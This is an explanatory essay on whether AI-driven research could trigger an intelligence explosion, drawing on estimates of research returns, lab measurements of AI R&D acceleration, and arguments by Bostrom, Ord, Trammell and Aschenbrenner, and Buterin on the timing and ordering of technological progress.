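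In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They expect new weapons, new ways to seize power and questions about the moral status of digital minds to arrive in rapid succession, along with medical advances and great wealth. At that pace, a government that once had a year to respond to an invention would have about five weeks. They also think people can't leave all these problems to a future superintelligence, because some decisions will have to be made before it exists.

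### When each improvement pays for the next

Better AI software allows more AI research to be done, but each further improvement usually takes more research to find. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or dies out depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the laboratory has a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then lets it run twice as many AI researchers. Let A be the efficiency of the software and S all the research done so far. Let r be the number of times A doubles whenever S doubles, so that

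A ∝ S^r and dS/dt ∝ A

To double A, the laboratory must multiply S by 2^(1/r). The amount of research needed therefore grows by that factor from one doubling to the next. But after each doubling there are twice as many researchers to do it, so

time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

At r = 1, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table uses a first doubling time of one year.

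| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

At r = 1.2 every doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but the research force has doubled, so progress accelerates. In the economists' equation for ideas, r corresponds to λ/(1 − φ), which makes r > 1 the same condition as λ + φ > 1. (The table takes λ as 1. Other values change the spacing of the doublings but not the threshold.)

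Fields differ widely on this measure. The economy-wide figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imply an r of about 0.3. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, which gives an r of about 5. However, the denser chips didn't do the research that produced the next ones.

When r is near the threshold, the early doublings would not reliably show whether doubling times were shrinking or growing. The second doubling takes just under 11 months at r = 1.2 and just over 14 at r = 0.8. A new training method or a delayed shipment of chips could easily account for that difference. No laboratory would reach the infinite column, because r must fall as software approaches its limits.

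### Is r above 1?

Nobody has yet run the experiment, so economists infer r from historical data. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

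Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates, which the table below sets out by field.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| AI models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer vision, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
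| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. The main difficulty is measuring the numerator, algorithmic progress, which researchers define as the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Their estimates of it vary widely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year. The next table keeps that assumption and changes only the estimate of algorithmic progress. The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the others come from surveys by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues.

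| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training gains that don't depend on a model's scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | 0.1 |
| Computing power for initial training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 0.9 |
| Computing power to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, low estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Progress inferred from many benchmarks | 6 times | 1.6 |
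| All stages of development, high estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

An r of 2.1 would mean an explosion within a few years of full automation, while 0.1 would mean stagnation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, which favours the higher figures. But the lowest figure raises a serious problem for anyone who expects software to improve quickly on fixed hardware. Many of the best-known advances helped large models far more than small ones. One study attributed all but a factor of 2.6 of the nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to such advances.

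Laboratories discovered those methods while their computing power was growing rapidly, and it isn't clear that they could keep finding similar ones if that growth stopped. But they already own enormous numbers of chips, so there may be plenty left to discover at the present scale. Researchers can't tell from past data which is true, because computing power was always growing.

The simple derivation also assumes that more researchers can make up for less skilled ones. Tadepalli notes that, under the usual equation, some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A more realistic version divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. An explosion then requires both software efficiency and the automation of the remaining human tasks to increase quickly enough.

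To estimate the second rate, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That looks fast enough, since the estimated return is 3.45 and the required return is 1, although the interval again extends below 1. In random draws from the plausible range of every input, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. It mostly reflects ignorance about how fast efficiency grows, and learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty.

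People still do much of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds it up enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

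They compare this with a generous reading of Anthropic's experience. Its staff reported in early 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. AI had given no clear benefit in February 2025, and capability had risen 16 points since then, so each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about tenfold. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though it was getting stronger.

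That conclusion is uncertain because the 15% threshold depends on an r of 1. With the high estimate of algorithmic progress, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The 9% is probably also too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge most of this uncertainty and ask companies to publish better data, starting with how fast their algorithms improve.

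Even a self-sustaining loop may last only a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will improve some parts of the process more than others. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on one procedure and half on another. If AI eliminates the computing power needed for the first, the run needs half as much in total, but there are no further savings until somebody improves the second. They also think AI could become superb at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, but improve much less at the messier work needed for a century of progress in a decade.

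### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

AI research also needs chips for experiments. If a laboratory can test only 100 ideas a month, a million AI researchers with a million ideas may not help much, though they could choose the 100 more carefully or find tests that need less computing. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far thinking can substitute for computing. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and the r > 1 condition applies. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually holds research back however many AI researchers there are.

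Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years, and the companies bought far more of it for each researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

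Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, allowing that the most useful experiments may be those run at nearly the scale of the best current models. As models grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies kept devoting more of their budgets to computing. When computing is measured by the number of these experiments it allows, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

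The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing and assumed it was always a third of the amount used to train the main models. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong would not matter, but if it changed over the years, the second result could be far off.

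Measuring how well small experiments predict full-size results might reveal more about the compute bottleneck than another round of estimates from company budgets. If researchers can reliably predict how an idea will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would need. Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion stays the same as long as AI is no better than people at such predictions. If AI keeps getting better at them, a fixed stock of chips yields more and more useful experiments, which eases the bottleneck.

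Companies and their critics disagree about how much more productive researchers must become to double AI progress. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, the company said that doubling its overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. It understands the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to require making them about eight times as fast.

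Suppose that multiplying researchers' output by u multiplies progress by u^a. The three positions then differ only in a.

| Position | Gain in researchers' output needed to double progress | Implied a | Progress if researchers are four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | about 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands it | about 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
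| Redwood Research | about 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |

Salaries offer a rough check on the value of *a*. A company that spends its budget sensibly will spend more on whichever input adds more, so *a* should be close to labour's share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which favours the middle row. The share may have fallen since, because spending on chips has grown quickly.

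### Forty-five times the code

Code is the easiest output to count. The number of lines each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the company's figure for code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). This increase does not mean that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast.

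In July, METR (2026) calculated how much an eightfold rise in code might increase researchers' output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and if more code can partly make up for less of everything else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mainly speeds up unimportant code, the factor is about 2.3 to 2.7. The calculation also assumes that new lines of code are as useful as old ones, but AI often writes longer programs than people do for the same purpose, and it makes barely useful programs easy enough to be worth writing. If half of the new code is padding, the true increase in code is fourfold and researchers' output doubles.

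Researchers' output must then pass through the laboratory's other limits, such as computing. With a at one third, the steps look like this.

| Rise in code | Rise in researchers' output | Rise in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 45 times | 6.7 times | 1.9 times |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a huge increase can lead to a much smaller gain in the final result. As AI speeds up some stages, the others take up a larger share of the total time. The Decoder reports that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code.

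Ordinary software companies show the same pattern. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and integrate it with everything else, and customers have limited use for new programs.

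Controlled trials should measure the effect of AI better than lines of code can, but they have had trouble keeping up with new tools. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some of their tasks with AI and some without. AI made them 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That result is now out of date. When METR (2026) repeated the exercise with later tools, returning developers finished 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero.

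METR thinks the real gain was larger, because the new trial missed people and tasks that would have shown it. Developers who rely on AI have good reason to avoid a study that may forbid them to use it, or to withhold the tasks where it helps them most. This problem gets worse as the tools improve.

Surveys avoid the problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey published in May, technical workers told METR (2026) that AI made their work about three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave lower figures than other groups, perhaps because they had learned from their trials how unreliable such impressions are.

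### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its AI research and development is automated. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work with complete autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

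Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the same figure, which people could easily mistake for a speed-up. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, though Claude's help with the other tasks could add a good deal more. Anthropic also weights tasks by the staff time they take, so a task that Claude has already made quick counts for little. Claude rated its own role in the work, but a consistent bias in its ratings would affect the figure itself more than the change since February.

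Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But a few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

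A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but both could be true. Chip density grew at a steady rate for decades only because the industry kept increasing its research effort. AI may similarly be making up for the growing difficulty of discoveries at Google DeepMind, in which case the index would rise steadily even though AI was contributing a lot. Testing this would require knowing how fast the index would have risen without AI, which no company can observe.

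The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The study's main result, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

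METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, Anthropic would still have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) states that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

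The twofold figure calls for caution. Different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, and AI improves fastest on that kind of work.

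Progress has jumped by this much before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories started training models to reason at length before answering. METR's comparison period begins just before that change, so the later acceleration comes on top of it. But the precedent shows that one good idea can nearly double the pace of progress, which may then settle down again.

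Anthropic's own view shifted during the year. In its August risk report, it said AI had made research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that definition.

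Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that superintelligence would be less than a year away if the acceleration simply compounded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes a similar extrapolation seriously but allows that bottlenecks could appear. Both present the extrapolation as naive, and one reason to doubt it is that part of the recent gain comes from laboratories giving computing power to AI agents for the first time. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Even if that share had started at 0.1%, it could now rise no more than tenfold before reaching 100%. Further acceleration would have to come from more chips or more efficient software, which brings back the question of r.

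Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

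## Differential acceleration and the long-run value of speed

Even if AI laboratories can double the pace of progress, people may have good reasons not to want them to. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both counted the lives that would be lost to a year's delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar count for thousands of galaxies and concluded that safety should come well ahead of speed.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

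In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, each second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could live as simulations on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

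This looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. But the delays that people can cause last years or decades, and galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, each equally good, and humanity has a probability p of reaching it. Then

expected value = p × (1 billion years − delay)

Lowering p by one percentage point is as bad as a delay of 10 million years if p is close to 1, or about 20 million years if p is one half. Bostrom concluded that anyone trying to maximise total welfare should concentrate on reducing existential risk.

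The result depends on valuing a good year equally whenever it comes. If people discount future welfare by 1% a year, a percentage point is worth only a year or two of delay. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, but governments routinely use it.

### Skipping a year

The philosopher Toby Ord found a gap in the more familiar argument that people should want progress sooner because it makes life better. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well things are going at each moment. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he considers shifting the whole curve a year to the left, so that science, wealth, laws and morals all reach each stage of their development a year earlier.

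If a civilisation's yearly value rises from 1 unit now to 10 units in its final year, advancing it by a year means skipping a year worth 1. If an asteroid or the death of the sun sets the end date, the civilisation gets an extra year worth about 10 at the end, for a net gain of about 9. But if it ends because of something it invents, such as a weapon that anyone can build, the end also comes a year sooner, so nothing replaces the skipped year and the civilisation loses 1. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

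Without claiming that progress is bad, he argues that historians' evidence of how much it has improved life can't show whether advancing it is good, because that also depends on how humanity will end. He thinks economists overlooked this because their models usually run for ever, so there is always more of the curve to bring forward.

With these numbers, advancing progress is still a good bet. If q is the probability that progress sets the end date, the expected gain is 9(1 − q) − q, which is positive when q is below 90%. But both the gain and the loss are tiny. If civilisation could last a million years at 10 units a year, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth 100,000 units. The effect of speed on the chance of a catastrophe therefore matters much more than its effect on the date.

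### Getting through the danger quickly

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that speed usually lowers that chance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with the hazard rate, the probability per year that humanity destroys itself. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future years, then

probability of surviving indefinitely = e^(−X)

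If the hazard never falls towards zero, X, the total hazard summed over time, is infinite and disaster is certain at any speed. If the hazard does fall, X can be finite, and spending less time in the dangerous period makes it smaller. For example, 50 years at a hazard of 0.2% a year give X = 0.1 and a 90% chance of survival. Passing through the same stages of technology in 25 years raises the chance to 95%. Stopping halfway would keep the hazard at 0.2% a year for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a return to the world of 1924, which would be safer at first but would make people live through the nuclear standoffs again.

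They expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, an extra car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for protection. In the model,

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps instead of sacrificing for safety. At first nobody sacrifices anything, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with A. Beyond a certain level of wealth, x starts falling fast enough to bring the hazard down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

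In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the annual risk of existential catastrophe (the hazard) is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.011, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a gain of that size is worth millions of years of delay. The 65% is not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs partly to make the hazard curve clear.

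The argument depends on several assumptions. Extra consumption must lose value quickly as people get richer, or they will never spend enough on safety. Everything relevant to safety must also speed up together. In one of the paper's counterexamples, protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival drops to zero.

The danger must also come mostly from having a technology rather than from introducing it. If people invent things k times as fast and the hazard is multiplied by k^ζ, the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another is multiplied by k^(ζ − 1). In the table, speed doubles and safety policy stays the same.

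| ζ | Where the danger comes from | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Living with a technology | Halved |
| 0.5 | Partly from living with it, partly from introducing it | Down 29% |
| 1 | Introducing it, with the same risk at any pace | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Introducing it, with more risk when inventions come close together | Up 41% |

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A reader of an earlier draft, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that a thousand-year halt should make the world safer, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a complete halt is safest if the risk comes only from introducing technologies. The objection does not hold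 for nuclear weapons, which would still exist during the halt.

Finally, the argument depends on governments responding sensibly to danger. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another copy of the same discussion, contains the objection that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that wealth doesn't remove this fear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result. They also point out that their model doesn't support opposing regulation, because in it growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

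Their case is good when applied to dangers such as nuclear war, which people already face every year. It is weaker for superintelligence, where much of the danger would come from the first launch. AI can speed up some safety work, but if legislation and treaties still take as long as before, the situation resembles the paper's counterexample.

### People who are alive now

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets future generations aside and works out what would be best for existing people. They have about 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence's help, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching the superintelligence immediately then lengthens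 the average life if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

The patient might do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon. If one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points multiplied by the chance of success. The waits below follow from this rule if the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year.

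| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Rapid safety progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done. Very slow progress can make waiting pointless because deaths during the delay outweigh the reduction in risk. In one scenario, the best plan is to wait 14 years and then launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

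"Astronomical Waste" (2003) concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years, whereas the rule above would justify a delay of about five months. The difference comes almost entirely from whether people who don't exist yet count. People who argue about the right speed for AI without settling that question are likely to talk past each other.

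Five months is also too short, because the constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a brief delay. At one person in 40 per year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a delay of a few years. At the actual death rate, a percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months.

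Bostrom adds refinements that mostly favour waiting a little longer. People may discount distant years, or may value the first extra century of life more than the tenth. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then hold back deployment for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests help if people are willing to act on them, launching sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. The best date also depends on the person, since someone old, ill or poor has more to gain from haste than someone young and comfortable.

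In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for it. Because of the averaging in Bostrom's model, a plan that killed 97% of people for certain and gave the rest 1,400 years of life each would score slightly better than leaving everyone alone, though hardly anybody would accept such a plan.

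However, Bostrom warns in his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper isn't a final verdict, since it leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk, which he had originally planned to analyse. A commenter on the LessWrong version defends studying the interests of existing people as one part of a more complicated moral view. That is reasonable, but a reader who gives even a little weight to future generations will end up much closer to the 2003 paper, because its numbers are so much larger.

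### Changing the order

In all of these calculations, technology moves forwards or backwards more or less as a block. Ord points out that advancing some kinds of progress relative to others is a different intervention, with a different justification. Bostrom proposed this in a 2002 paper on existential risks, calling it "differential technological development". He wanted people to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many countries could build weapons with it, since secrets are hard to take back once they have spread.

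An example with invented numbers shows how differential acceleration differs from general acceleration. Suppose a technique that would let a small group create a pandemic virus becomes easy in ten years, and a good defence arrives in twenty. Each year in between carries a 1% chance of disaster.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
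| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Everything comes five years earlier | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Only the danger goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 20 | 15 | 14.0% |
| Only the defence comes five years earlier | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
| The defence comes ten years earlier | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 | 0% |

The third row is a simplified version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. But people who can speed up the defence alone get the same benefit without doubling the speed of everything else, and if they speed up the defence enough, they can remove the danger entirely.

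Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders in 2022. *Differential technology development* mentions research funding, regulation, philanthropy and corporate policy as ways to apply it. The technologies to favor include those that protect against a dangerous technology and low-risk substitutes for it. The original working paper cites low-emission technologies as a precedent, because governments deliberately advanced them ahead of fossil fuels. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change the timing of its arrival, and Sandbrink and his colleagues find both possible in some cases.

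One of the co-authors, Sandberg, traces the idea much further back in *Differential Technology Development*, to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed defensive warfare and helped besieged cities, hoping to make conquest impractical.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a case for changing the order in which technologies are developed, even briefly. Von Neumann saw no cure for progress, but he seems to have thought that a few years of differential development were feasible. Those years could be very valuable if very powerful AI is close.

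### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin popularized the idea under the name "d/acc", a play on e/acc. In a November 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto, he praised technology but warned against some uses of it, above all careless work on superintelligence. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The approach covers protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation.

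He defends each part by considering what happens without it. Accelerating without favouring defence may avoid one dictator, but it leaves a world in which attacking is easy, so people will eventually accept whoever offers protection. Those who want defence but don't mind central control forget that the central authority can itself cause the problem. During the Covid pandemic, he notes, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. Those who want defence without acceleration have to stop everyone else from advancing, which gives an advantage to whoever is best at cheating.

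Decentralisation separates d/acc from Bostrom's original idea, which would allow a single government to own all the defences. It also rules out some defences: Buterin would reject constant surveillance of every citizen, even though it might well stop a terrorist from making a virus.

In May 2026, Buterin returned to the theme in an interview published by Andreessen's investment firm. In the interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", which helps people stay safe and coordinate without taking away their freedom.

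### Cleaning the air

Buterin illustrates d/acc with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter and ventilate their air heavily. Pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people then put on masks, and stay at home if they test positive. Transmission falls so far that the disease dies out within two months.

Far-ultraviolet light could do much of what those filters do. Ordinary germicidal lamps emit at a wavelength of about 254 nanometres, which damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria but also burns eyes and skin. Light at about 222 nanometres also destroys microbes, but the outermost layers of skin and eye absorb nearly all of it before it reaches cells it could harm. People can therefore stay in the room with the lamps on. The lamps also produce a little ozone, so the room still needs fresh air.

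In a restaurant with an infected person, for example, the amount of virus in the air levels off when it is removed as fast as the person breathes it out, so the level is inversely proportional to the removal rate. If ventilation, settling and natural decay together remove as much virus as three air changes an hour, and lamps add the equivalent of another twelve, the level falls to a fifth. At low doses, infections fall roughly in proportion to the level of virus, so the lamps would prevent about 80% of transmission through the room's air.

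Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and 70% of that transmission happens through the air in rooms with lamps. The lamps reduce that number to 3 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), or about 1.3. If the 60% who follow Buterin's protocol each cut their own transmission by half, the number falls by another 30%.

| Measures | People infected by each case | New infections in the tenth round, from one case |
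|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 59,000 |
| Masks and staying at home | 2.1 | 1,700 |
| Lamps | 1.3 | 16 |
| Both | 0.92 | Fewer than 1 |

The figures are illustrative, but they show why passive protection is valuable. The two measures stop the epidemic only when combined, and with the lamps people have to change their behaviour much less. The lamps also work before anyone has identified the virus. They would help less when two people talk face to face, because the virus crosses the gap before the light has time to act.

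Few restaurant owners would buy equipment to clean their indoor air, because most of the benefit goes to people their customers would have infected later. Noah Smith's point about inventions that markets don't fund therefore also applies to defensive technology. A government could require clean air in its building code, as it requires fire exits.

Buterin would rather avoid central planning. He has worked on ways to let many people allocate money to public goods together. In the newest, "deep funding", jurors judge whether one project contributed more than another to a particular result. People are much better at this than at judging a project's value to humanity. In a well-known study, participants offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. AI models estimate the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the mechanism favours the models that best match the jurors'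 answers.

### Knowing what will help the defender

Far-ultraviolet lamps are easy to classify as defensive because an attacker has almost no use for them. Many other technologies are harder to classify. A program that finds security flaws helps both a software company fix them and a thief exploit them. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used cheap sea drones to drive back much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but another country could use similar drones against merchant ships. Even a perfect missile shield can be threatening, since a country that no longer fears retaliation can attack more freely.

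People can still make useful distinctions within a field. A mathematical proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw helps an attacker much less than a list of flaws does. Monitoring sewage for new diseases is safer than making viruses more infectious to study them. In each case, the test is whether a malicious person would pay for the result. That test won't work for everything, but a funder only needs enough clear cases to spend the money on.

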